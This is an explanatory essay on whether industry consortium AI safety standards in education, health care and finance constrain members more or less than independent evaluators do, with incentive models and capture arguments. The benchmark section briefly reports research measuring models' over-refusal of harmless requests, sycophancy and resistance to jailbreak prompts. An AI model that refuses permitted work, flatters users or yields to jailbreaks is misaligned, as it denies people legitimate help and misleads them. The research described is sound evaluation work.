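# Credibility of sector consortium AI safety benchmarks compared with independent evaluators

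## What a sector consortium benchmark is and what it is compared with

A sector consortium writes shared standards for its members, who come largely from one industry and its customers. Such consortiums now write standards for safe artificial intelligence in education, health care and finance, and some also certify products or organisations. Developers also test their own systems, outside organisations test them under contract or through public access, and government agencies run tests or enforce the law.

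Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policy should build on what industry knows and also provide strong ways to check its safety claims independently. Consortium standards plainly draw on industry knowledge. The dispute is over how much checking comes with them and whether they change how members behave.

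### Benchmarks, controls, pledges, certificates and audits

Companies and journalists use several terms almost interchangeably for arrangements that differ a good deal.

- Benchmark: a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of technology companies and universities, built one that *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes, with 43,090 prompts and a grading system.
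- Control framework: a list of practices an organisation should have in place, which assessors usually check through documents without testing the product. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework has 230 control objectives, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*.
- Pledge: a public promise to follow stated principles. More than 100 companies have committed themselves to the principles of the EDSAFE AI Alliance, an education consortium, as ClassLink's *Leading Education & Technology Companies Commit to Ensuring AI is Safe* announced.
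- Certification: a statement by a named body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances, relies on independent certifiers.
- Audit: a systematic examination of records and practices against set requirements. Some leading AI developers hire auditors to examine their information security, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note.

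*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes gathering evidence about a product from vouching for it. Testing, inspection and auditing produce evidence. A certificate is a statement based on that evidence, so it can be no more reliable than the examination that produced it. Certificates must come from someone other than the manufacturer or the user. When manufacturers vouch for their own products, the statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity.

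The primer uses a water pipe to illustrate good requirements. One standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and supplies a test method; another requires copper of a given gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer the first kind, a performance standard, where possible. A benchmark resembles the pressure test, while a control framework is closer to the copper requirement, applied to how a company is run.

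Some consortium "benchmarks" contain no test to run on an AI system. Government Technology reported that an education AI company had co-founded EDSAFE to define "industry benchmarks". EDSAFE AI Alliance's *S.A.F.E. Benchmarks* describes the group's central document, the SAFE Benchmarks Framework, as "a policy process and roadmap". The framework's four headings are safety, accountability, fairness and efficacy, and THE Journal's *EdSAFE AI Alliance Relaunched to Promote AI 'Safety' in Education* (2023) listed a "do no harm" approach under safety. A tutoring program can't be tested against "do no harm" until someone decides which answers count as harm, how many questions to ask and what score is too low. Outside education, the corporate policy benchmarks in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *RAISE Benchmarks* similarly assess an organisation's internal AI policies.

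A list of controls can still be useful. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes the finance framework as more than a governance checklist, and a specific control can constrain a bank more than an easy test constrains a software vendor. Consortiums can also write tests. MLCommons has done so, and AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety* describes an industry group working on benchmarks and tools, with finance, health care and education among its intended fields.

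What a scheme tests matters as well as whether a product can fail it, and even tests in the strict sense have gaps. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent covered only known risks defined in advance. They also found that 79 per cent relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which hide how severe a failure is. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. The early MLCommons benchmark named thirteen categories of hazard but tested only seven, so a good grade gave a buyer no information about the other six.

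### Four kinds of evaluator

Here, an outside evaluator is anyone who tests or audits an AI system, other than its developer or a consortium the developer belongs to. The table shows the usual arrangements for the four kinds of evaluator, though individual schemes differ.

| Evaluator | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own staff | Its own staff | The developer | The developer, as it chooses | Management, by delaying or changing a product |
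| Sector consortium | Committees of members, often with invited experts | Members themselves, or a laboratory | Members, donors or applicants for certificates | The consortium, under its own rules | The consortium, by refusing a certificate or delisting a member |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, within the access it obtains | The evaluator | The company tested, or philanthropy | The evaluator, unless a contract limits it | Nobody directly; buyers and regulators may act on the findings |
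| Government body | The agency, often after consulting industry | The agency, or laboratories it recognises | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | The agency, within confidentiality law | Regulators, by fines, recalls or bans; testing institutes usually cannot |

Delisting means removing a company from a scheme's public list of members or certificate holders. It is normally the heaviest penalty a consortium has.

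Self-testing is sometimes reasonable. Carnahan and Phelps write that suppliers generally declare their own conformity when a defective product would do little damage, when penalties are adequate, or when someone can take bad products off the market. Defective software that advises on a patient's treatment could do serious damage, and both penalties and market removal depend on public authorities.

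Consortiums are hard to classify in the standard vocabulary. Carnahan and Phelps include trade associations among the organisations that operate third-party certification programmes, but an association may well be independent of any single member while depending on its members as a group. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, counts a laboratory as independent if it has no interest in the supplier and no user interest in the product. A laboratory owned jointly by vendors and their customers would struggle to meet that test.

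Outside evaluators have a different weakness, which is that they depend on developers for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate confidential contracts that settle scope, access and publication rights. Often the company being tested also picks and pays the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this issuer-pays arrangement with the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis. In response, recent US state laws and bills provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that even when evaluators work inside the developer's offices, excessive company control over their notes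 or records could undermine the assessment.

Writing a test and running it also need separate columns. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published record shows no Kenyan role in running the models. Across twelve African evaluation projects, those that controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. The same reasoning applies to a consortium whose members write a sound test and then run it on their own products.

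"Government" covers bodies with very different powers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafts voluntary guidance on benchmark testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests cannot serve every purpose of evaluation. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST also runs a programme that scores models on data their developers cannot see, which reduces the chance that a model has trained on the answers. Neither activity carries a penalty, whereas the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratory testing of children's products and can enforce this requirement through recalls and civil or criminal penalties.

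Each arrangement makes capture possible, meaning that the companies a standard is meant to check could control the standard or its enforcement. A captured standard may be lax, or it may be strict in ways that mainly burden competitors.

### Constraint, signalling and the selection effect

A standard produces constraint when it leads a member to change its conduct in a way it otherwise would not have. Signalling is the use of membership or a certificate to show buyers or regulators that a company is safe, whether or not its conduct changed. The two can occur together. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* says its benchmarks are meant both to guide development and to support purchasing decisions. Signalling need not be dishonest, since a careful company may want its customers to know that it is careful.

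A membership announcement reads the same whether or not the company has changed its products. Boclips, which supplies educational videos, said that joining EDSAFE's Industry Council "reinforces its commitment" to bringing AI into education. Wayside Publishing also announced its membership with a statement of commitment to safe, accountable, fair and effective AI. Both statements could be sincere even if neither company changed its products.

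A signal is informative only if it is harder for careless companies to send than for careful ones. Council members pay no fees, according to the EDSAFE AI Alliance, so fees, at least, do not separate careful companies from careless ones. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI markets without credible audits are prone to adverse selection, because responsible developers bear the costs of caution while others make similar claims at lower cost. They argue from incentives and do not measure the effect.

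Even good data on members' conduct can mislead about whether a scheme works. Careful firms may join first, which would make members look safer than non-members from the day the scheme opens. This is a selection effect, a difference that the scheme did not cause. The law may also change while the scheme is running, which would improve the conduct of members and non-members alike.

Invented figures make the point. Suppose that two years into a scheme, members' products fail an independent safety test 4 per cent of the time and non-members' products fail 10 per cent of the time. The scheme seems to have done well. Now suppose that before it began the rates were 5 and 11 per cent. The estimate of the scheme's effect is the change among members minus the change among non-members:

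(4 − 5) − (10 − 11) = 0

The six-point gap was there from the start, and the one-point fall on both sides has some common cause, perhaps a new law. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It removes fixed differences between the groups and changes that affect both equally, but it works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme.

That assumption can fail in several ways. Regulators may watch larger firms more closely, and those firms may also be more likely to join. In finance, the effects of membership and regulation are especially hard to separate, since Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) lists federal and state regulators among the participants in the partnership that produced the AI framework. Non-members may copy a published standard, which makes its measured effect too small. Companies with poor records may join to deflect criticism, so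 selection can also make the scheme look less effective than it is.

### Signs that a standard constrains

A careful reader can first check whether a benchmark requires more than members already did or the law already demanded. This check needs only the text, and it can rule out a good deal. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that helped develop the finance framework, also has a voluntary cybersecurity profile. One tier of that profile includes the minimum requirements that US financial privacy law places on regulated firms, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Services Sector-Specific Goals* (2026). A firm that meets those items has done what the law already required, though the profile may have helped it comply in a more organized way. Even a strict requirement has no effect if nobody applies it.

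Published failures are better evidence. When every applicant passes, an outsider cannot tell whether the applicants are all good or the test is easy. Delistings are also evidence if the consortium gives the reason, because a company that leaves over unpaid dues has not been disciplined. A consortium that has never delisted a member may have excellent members, but it has not yet shown that it will act against a bad one.

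Delayed or altered products come closer to meeting the definition of constraint, because they link a specific finding to a specific change. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes identified safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. The developers might have found these problems themselves, but it is documented that the fixes followed the testing. A similar record from a consortium would be strong evidence in its favour.

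The most convincing sign that a consortium's scheme works is that its members improve more than comparable non-members. Showing this requires measurements from before the scheme began and a group of similar companies that stayed out. A consortium that wants to recruit the whole industry has little reason to leave such a group outside.

### The three sectors

The sectors differ in what their consortiums have produced. EDSAFE offers principles and a company commitment. The Coalition for Health AI planned a national network of assurance laboratories to test vendors' products for prospective buyers. The finance framework gives institutions controls to put in place.

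| Sector | Main consortium scheme | Main outside evaluator | Main public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | EDSAFE AI Alliance's SAFE framework | Common Sense Media, a non-profit that publishes risk ratings of AI products | Federal Trade Commission, for children's privacy and deceptive claims |
| Health care | Coalition for Health AI | No single body; university researchers test some products on patient records | Food and Drug Administration, for software that qualifies as a medical device |
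| Finance | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | No single body; institutions hire validators and auditors | Federal and state financial regulators |

The third column has the least in it, and the growth of outside evaluation has not yet added much to it. Kalkar and colleagues observe that plans for IVOs focus on the most advanced general-purpose models and on catastrophic risks, with little worked out for AI products in everyday use. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator examined. Brundage and colleagues, who focus on the developers of advanced models, accept that high-risk settings need sector-specific assessment as well.

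Consortiums and outside evaluators often examine different things, which makes them harder to compare directly. A hospital considering a triage tool might find a government test of the tool's underlying model and a consortium's list of good practices for the vendor, but no test of the tool itself.

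## The case for standards run by the sector itself

Leaders in all three sectors defend consortium standards mainly on practical grounds, arguing that consortium members know the field and that rules from public authorities are late or missing. Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), told Health Affairs (2025) that he welcomed federal interest in "self regulatory guidelines and guardrails" developed with private organisations, rather than top-down regulation.

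However, he also hopes for an overarching federal framework, as Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. Erin Mote, who runs the education non-profit InnovateEDU and leads EDSAFE, similarly asked a Senate committee for a fully staffed federal office for educational technology that would work with NIST on standard evaluation metrics (Mote, 2026, *The Future of K12 Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

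### Expertise and access to data

Anderson says people in health care already agree that AI should be fair and transparent but have no agreed way to measure either. In NIH Collaboratory's podcast interview *Public-Private Partnerships in the Trustworthy Health AI Ecosystem*, he asks how to measure bias in a generative model, or the performance of a tool that summarises clinical notes. CHAI therefore set up working groups of 20 to 40 members to agree on technical definitions and metrics. According to Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, its later groups cover narrower subjects such as sepsis and mental health chatbots.

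The finance framework similarly adds detail. NIST's general framework has three levels: functions, categories and subcategories. The finance version adds a fourth, with control objectives, sample controls and the evidence an assessor should expect to see, according to the Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply to a consultation by the international Financial Stability Board. Lowenstein Sandler reports that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop the finance version.

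Members also hold data that outsiders lack. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes a 2025 project in which two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, supplied patient data to the company BeeKeeper AI. The company could then test different vendors' heart failure algorithms on de-identified records in a secure environment. An evaluator without a hospital partner would find that test very hard to run.

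Members' expertise is a better reason to let them help write a test than to let them run it. The BeeKeeper project shows that hospitals can supply the data while someone else does the testing. The argument also depends on members contributing what they know without steering the test towards what suits their employers. Orr-Ewing puts industry at 75 per cent of CHAI's membership. Anderson answers that a startup's vote in a working group counts as much as Microsoft's, and that the largest technology companies fill only a few of the seats. Equal votes make it harder for one company to dominate, but they help little if large and small vendors all prefer an easier test.

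In Tanner's report, Anderson asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said that nobody knows. Clinicians can estimate how many patients each figure would harm, but how much harm to accept is partly a public decision, and an industry's expertise gives it no special claim to make that decision.

### Speed and the shortage of regulators

Mote calls generative AI an "arrival technology". Schools normally buy software after a pilot and a risk review, but students and teachers brought chatbots into classrooms themselves. In a survey she cites, the share of school districts with formal AI guidelines rose from 57 to 79 per cent in a year. Even an imperfect ready-made text could help districts that are writing rules this quickly.

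In health care, regulators are short of staff as well as time. The Biden administration cited the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) lack of staff and resources when it backed industry-led assurance, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its health department also expected applications to be too numerous and varied for government to evaluate alone. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Mello Addresses US House Panel on Advancing AI in Health Care*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told the panel that the FDA works under an antiquated framework and that its legal authority falls short in some areas.

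State legislatures have been moving quickly but without coordination. Tanner counts more than 280 bills affecting AI in health care in the first half of 2026, 33 of which had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Anderson warns that vendors facing 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it".

These arguments help the consortiums only if they finish standards that people use. Anderson expected two of CHAI's planned assurance laboratories to be running by the end of 2024, but the coalition abandoned the network early in 2025. A shortage of officials is also a reason to hire any competent evaluator outside government, whether or not it belongs to the industry. And a vendor that meets a private standard must still obey the law in every state where it sells, unless legislatures adopt that standard. CHAI is working with states on consistency, and so in effect accepts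 that its own documents can't provide it.

### Shared terms for buyers

The average American school district used 2,982 digital tools over a school year, according to figures in Mote's testimony. No purchasing office can examine that many products. Mote wants districts to choose products using five quality indicators developed by a coalition of education groups: safe, interoperable, usable, inclusive and evidence-based. Ohio is building a statewide repository of products around these indicators.

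Banks had a comparable problem with cybersecurity paperwork. Josh Magri, who heads the Cyber Risk Institute, said in *The CRI Profile*, a podcast from the financial industry's threat-sharing organisation, FS-ISAC, that firms faced around 3,000 questions from different regulators, and that a survey found their cyber teams spent 40 per cent of their time on compliance. The institute's Profile reduced the questions to about 277 statements. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* makes the same case for the AI framework and an accompanying glossary, arguing that inconsistent terms had hampered oversight.

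This is probably the safest of the practical arguments, because it can hold even if no member changes its behaviour. A bank that answers 277 questions instead of 3,000 has saved work even if its defences are unchanged. For the same reason, the saving is weak evidence about safety. CHAI asks vendors to describe their products to hospitals on standard forms, called model cards, and to share as much as they can without compromising intellectual property. A common form makes products easier to compare and omissions easier to notice, but a buyer still has to trust what the vendor wrote.

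Common terms also have to be widely used, and estimates of the Profile's use differ. Magri put its users in the thousands, while American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* gives a figure of nearly 50 financial institutions. Part of the gap may arise because the Profile is a free spreadsheet that anyone can download, which leaves no public record of who applies it.

### Local conditions of use

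A model that does well on a general test may do badly in a particular clinic. Anderson says a doctor shouldn't use a tool trained on one population on a patient from another, and compares doing so to using a pediatric stethoscope on an adult. In Tanner's report, he adds that even software that only renews existing prescriptions may need a patient's latest blood results, which may be a reason to change the dose or stop the drug. A test of the underlying model's medical knowledge would not show whether the software can see those results at a given clinic.

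Michael Pencina of Duke University, a co-founder of CHAI, argues for repeated local validation, in which each hospital keeps testing a tool on its own patients. He doesn't think hospitals should do all the work, and points out that a stent maker does not hand its product to a hospital with instructions to find out whether it is safe. Anderson adds that local testing usually comes after a hospital has paid for and configured the product, so buyers need independent evidence earlier. Both conclude that hospitals need external tests as well as local ones.

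The Cyber Risk Institute also wants requirements to scale with an institution's size, so that community banks don't bear compliance costs meant for global ones. Mote would apply strict controls to chatbots that simulate human relationships and lighter ones to, for example, a program that annotates text for dyslexic readers. Such tailoring doesn't require self-regulation, however, as Mote was asking Congress to do it.

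The argument for local testing is weakest on cost. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told Anderson that it already spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare. A rural clinic with no full-time IT employee can't do the same. A consortium may help most by sharing tools and pooling results, but results are still scarce. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work.

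### Why a member might comply

Even a well-written standard costs money to follow, and a member could save that money by joining the consortium and then ignoring the rules.

Shared reputation gives companies one reason to comply. If a chatbot harms a student, schools may become wary of every vendor's chatbot, so each company has a stake in its rivals' conduct. American nuclear operators reasoned this way when they founded a joint safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

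Each company, however, bears only part of the damage it causes. Suppose ten vendors of equal size sell to schools, and a testing programme would cost one of them $2 million but spare the industry an expected $8 million in lost sales. The vendor's share of that saving is $0.8 million, so it is better off skipping the tests and hoping the others do theirs. A vendor with 40 per cent of the market would save $3.2 million, so it would pay for the tests. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) similarly predict that firms with the most to lose from a damaged reputation will take the lead, and they cite the chemical and forestry industries as cases.

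Shared reputation therefore explains why large companies start consortiums better than it explains why small ones would follow their standards. The argument also assumes that buyers blame the whole industry for one vendor's failure. If schools blame only the vendor responsible, its competitors may gain customers.

Club theory offers a reason that applies to each member separately. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study of the environmental management standard ISO 14001, built on the economist James Buchanan's theory of clubs. A club good is one that many members can enjoy at once and that the club can withhold from everyone else. A respected label is a club good because one company's use of it takes nothing from the others, and companies outside the programme have no right to it.

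Most of what the label costs members is the cost of meeting the standard. For ISO 14001, setting up a management system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. In return, customers and regulators who can't observe a company's conduct directly have some reason to think better of the company. Potoski and Prakash argue that this reward can lead a company to adopt practices it would not otherwise have found worthwhile.

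The label keeps its value only if careless members lose it. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against shirking: external audits, information disclosure and sanctions. Strict rules put companies off, but a label that every company holds distinguishes none of them. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash see this tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs.

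Economic theory gives industry sponsorship some support. In *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) modelled programmes run by governments, industries and environmental groups. They found that a government unable to control a programme's size may prefer to let industry run it when the public benefits at stake are low enough. This result assumes perfect monitoring, which is a demanding condition. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compared the rules of more than 400 real programmes. It found that some had much more effective rules than others, and that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk.

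### The incentive to comply

A simple inequality captures what club theory asks of a consortium. A member that cares only about money will comply when

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that someone finds a breach, L is what the member then loses, and c is the cost of complying. Suppose proper testing costs a vendor $2 million and losing the label would cost it $10 million in sales. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected loss from cheating is 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.5 million, so the vendor saves money by cheating. At 25 per cent the expected loss rises to $2.5 million and complying is cheaper. The vendor breaks even when p equals c divided by L, which is 20 per cent in this example.

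A consortium therefore first needs a way to detect breaches. If it relies on members to report their own, p is little more than the chance that a customer, journalist or former employee discovers a breach.

The label must also be valuable enough to deter cheating. If it brought in only $1.5 million of sales, the vendor would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. Buyers determine the label's value, and some could raise it. Mote wants a minimum level of evidence to be the "non-negotiable ticket" into classrooms, which would put a vendor's entire school business at stake. Anderson says that hospitals' lawyers have begun to insist on external validation because federal civil rights rules can make providers liable for discriminatory algorithms. But a label from the vendor's own association may not satisfy those lawyers, because they want independent validation.

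Finally, the consortium has to be willing to remove the label. If it discovers a quarter of breaches but removes the label in only half of those cases, the expected loss in the example falls to 0.25 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $1.25 million, and cheating becomes profitable again. The consortium loses a member and suffers some embarrassment when it removes a label, so companies have reason to doubt that it will do so.

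The inequality leaves out companies that break rules because they don't know how to follow them. Potoski and Prakash note that this may be common among small firms, for which training would do more than a penalty. A vendor that would have run the tests anyway also meets the condition easily, so meeting it doesn't prove that the standard constrains the vendor.

### Legal force behind a voluntary promise

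A consortium can't fine anyone, but a public authority sometimes can. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, which the commission has long understood as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. No law obliges a company to adopt a consortium's standard, but a company that falsely advertises that it meets the standard may be breaking the law. The organisation behind a student-privacy pledge took this route when it delisted a company and then referred it to the commission.

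Legal exposure adds to L, the expected loss on discovery. In the earlier example, suppose the commission pursues one in five of the breaches that come to light, and each case costs the vendor $20 million. The expected loss then rises by $4 million to $14 million, and the break-even chance of detection drops from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. That could help a consortium with modest resources for inspection.

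Someone still has to find the breach, and the commission has to think the case is worth its time. The promise must also be public, because a framework that a company uses only internally creates no advertising claim to enforce. Most importantly, the promise must be specific enough to be proved false. It is easy to check a company's claim that it tests every release against a named benchmark and publishes the failures, but almost impossible to disprove a claim that it is committed to safe and accountable AI. A prudent company lawyer will recommend the vague wording, so a consortium that wants its standard to be legally enforceable has to require the specific wording.

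## The case against: weak tests and barriers to competitors

The companies that would have to keep a specific, enforceable promise usually draft it themselves. Some critics therefore expect consortium members to write tests they already pass, so that the label reassures buyers while the products stay the same. Others expect large companies to write tests that small rivals can't afford.

Both groups call the problem capture, and some critics make both charges at once. Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, then deputy secretary of health and human services and commissioner of the FDA, criticised CHAI in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They asked readers to imagine Boeing in charge of airline safety, where the worry is that it would go easy on itself. Yet their main complaint was that CHAI would "stifle" startups, which a standard that was cheap and easy for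 everyone to meet would not do.

### Tests that members already pass

Suppose five companies sell tutoring chatbots that give harmful answers to 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 per cent of a sample of pupils' questions, and they form a consortium to set a maximum rate. If all five must consent and none will accept a limit it fails, the limit will be 9 per cent. Every product then passes without improvement, and schools see the same label on the worst chatbot as on the best. If a bare majority can decide, three companies could agree on 4 per cent, and the other two would have to improve or leave. The criticism is therefore strongest where a consortium works by consensus.

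Kalkar and colleagues write that AI companies, meaning mainly the developers of the most advanced models, set their own rules and "grade their own homework". A consortium spreads decisions about testing among several companies but keeps them inside the industry. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a selection committee would assign an AI tutor an evaluator who knows both AI and education, and schools, teachers and parents would receive the findings. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would grow if lawmakers took this advice. This is a reason to check their proposal carefully, but it doesn't remove the incentive they describe.

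Bommasani and colleagues also want assessors without commercial or contractual ties to developers, and add that outsiders are more numerous and varied than any company's own testers. They use tobacco to show how an industry can weaken a warning. The first US rule on cigarette packets, in 1966, required a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The comparison is extreme, because tobacco companies were hiding their own research, and nobody has shown that an AI consortium has done the same.

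The consortiums' best reply is that buyers are members too. CHAI's Brian Anderson told Gizmodo (*Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*) that doctors and health systems, not vendors, are ultimately liable when they use a model. A liable hospital has good reason to vote against a 9 per cent limit. Reader (2024) reported that more than 600 of the roughly 1,800 organisations then signed up to CHAI were health systems. However, some of the large academic centres among them develop AI themselves or work with technology companies that do, so they aren't purely buyers.

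### Safetywashing and what followed

A test can also be easy to pass without anyone intending it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They gave each chat model a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The score was the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between them. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely that ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is the same, zero means there is no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

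| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33% |
| TAP | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −67% |

Scores on around half the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A tutoring company that rents its model could therefore score higher on such a test when its supplier releases a more capable one, without doing any safety work itself. Pupils may still benefit from truer answers, but the company and its consortium would deserve no credit for them. Scores on TruthfulQA also rose with the computing power used in training, so a test like it might favour vendors who can pay for larger models.

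Ren and colleagues suggest that companies report such scores partly for public relations, especially under regulatory scrutiny, but they didn't measure motives. They point out that Google DeepMind reported results from one part of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety metric, although the test's creators had included that part only as a comparison.

The models in that work date from 2024 or earlier, and later research has complicated the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Like the earlier work, they found some safety tests that tracked capability more closely than they tracked each other. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result in a commercial model's release, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. But they also found that tests with the same safety label often ranked models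 differently, which a single underlying capability can't explain. Refusal tests held up better. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so testing for both exposes a real trade-off. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a test is bad, since safety may have many parts.

Scoring rules can be weak too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches them all, and because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, that is also the share of its alarms that are correct. Its score is

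F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored best at not completing harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records. Some disagreement is normal because the tests measure different behaviour, but it means that a consortium's members can influence whose models rank highest by choosing among respectable tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a European Commission review that found misaligned incentives and gaming risks in AI benchmarking generally.

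### Five developers of safety benchmarks

If companies publish benchmark scores mainly for buyers, they probably use other evidence for their own decisions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University found some signs of this in *Between Rigor and Reality*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of them working in industry. The industry participants said they did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations, and instead used deliberate attempts to provoke failures, logs of real use and user feedback. One thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and another worried that the results could give developers a false sense of safety.

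Five interviews can show that this practice exists, but not how common it is. Even if only half of all such practitioners worked this way, four chosen at random would all do so one time in sixteen. Li and colleagues recruited participants mainly through their professional networks and social media, not at random. They relied on what participants told them and did not observe any evaluations. The participants had worked on mental health, bias and similar subjects, not specifically on consortium standards.

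The interviews don't show that the internal tests were weaker, either. Yu and colleagues found that 68 per cent of safety benchmarks use single exchanges, whereas a tutoring session can include dozens. A company may therefore have good technical reasons to test in its own way, but schools can't see the results.

A consortium might be well placed to improve how benchmarks are maintained. Participants often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and only one of the five updated his regularly. A consortium whose members have to use its test would at least hear from them when it stopped working.

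### Costs that small rivals cannot bear

The second criticism begins with costs that don't depend on a company's size. Suppose testing and documenting a product costs $400,000. That is 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a vendor that sells $200 million a year, but 40 per cent for a startup that sells $1 million. The large vendor would also prefer not to pay, but it gains overall if the startup leaves the market and this adds more than $400,000 to the vendor's profit.

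Startups and their investors made this case against CHAI's planned assurance laboratories. Punit Soni, who founded the medical software company Suki AI, told Reader that working only with technology giants raised the risk of regulatory capture. The AI Healthcare Working Group (2024) complained in a letter on the Justice Department's website that President Biden's executive order on AI imposed costs "that only the market giants can likely absorb". The group listed the laboratories as a further concern.

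Julie Yoo of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to who would do the testing. Several of the organisations expected to review products also ran programmes to develop their own, so a startup might have to submit its work to a competitor. Her firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in the matter, but the conflict she describes would be real even if the test were free.

O'Neill added that a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. He told Politico that, according to people in the industry, startups felt they needed to belong to CHAI, and he warned that it could become a "cartel". This version of the charge is the hardest to check because the pressure would come from customers' expectations, with no written rule to examine.

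CHAI has answered most of these points. Anderson told Reader that startups wanting a say should join, and the chair of CHAI's board promised dues on a sliding scale. By autumn 2025 Anderson counted 700 startups among 3,000 members, and he told Gizmodo that they join to learn what their customers want. Their membership doesn't settle the argument, since startups would also join in large numbers if they felt they had no choice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as founding partners, have guaranteed seats on a board that advises CHAI's directors on governance.

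The charge looks weaker against EDSAFE, whose council members pay no fees, and the Cyber Risk Institute, which wants lighter requirements for small banks.

### How one scheme can have both faults

A test can be too lax to protect pupils and still be expensive enough to keep out safer competitors. If the tutoring consortium kept its 9 per cent limit but required $400,000 of documentation before a product could take the test, every company that could pay would pass. A startup that couldn't pay would go without the label, even if its chatbot gave harmful answers only 2 per cent of the time, while the worst chatbot on the market would carry it.

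The obvious fix for each problem would make the other worse. To stop members passing too easily, the consortium could hire an independent laboratory and retest every year. If that raised the cost to $1 million, it would equal the startup's entire annual sales but only 0.5 per cent of the large vendor's. To help the startup, the consortium could let companies test themselves, but it would then be less likely to discover a breach by any of them.

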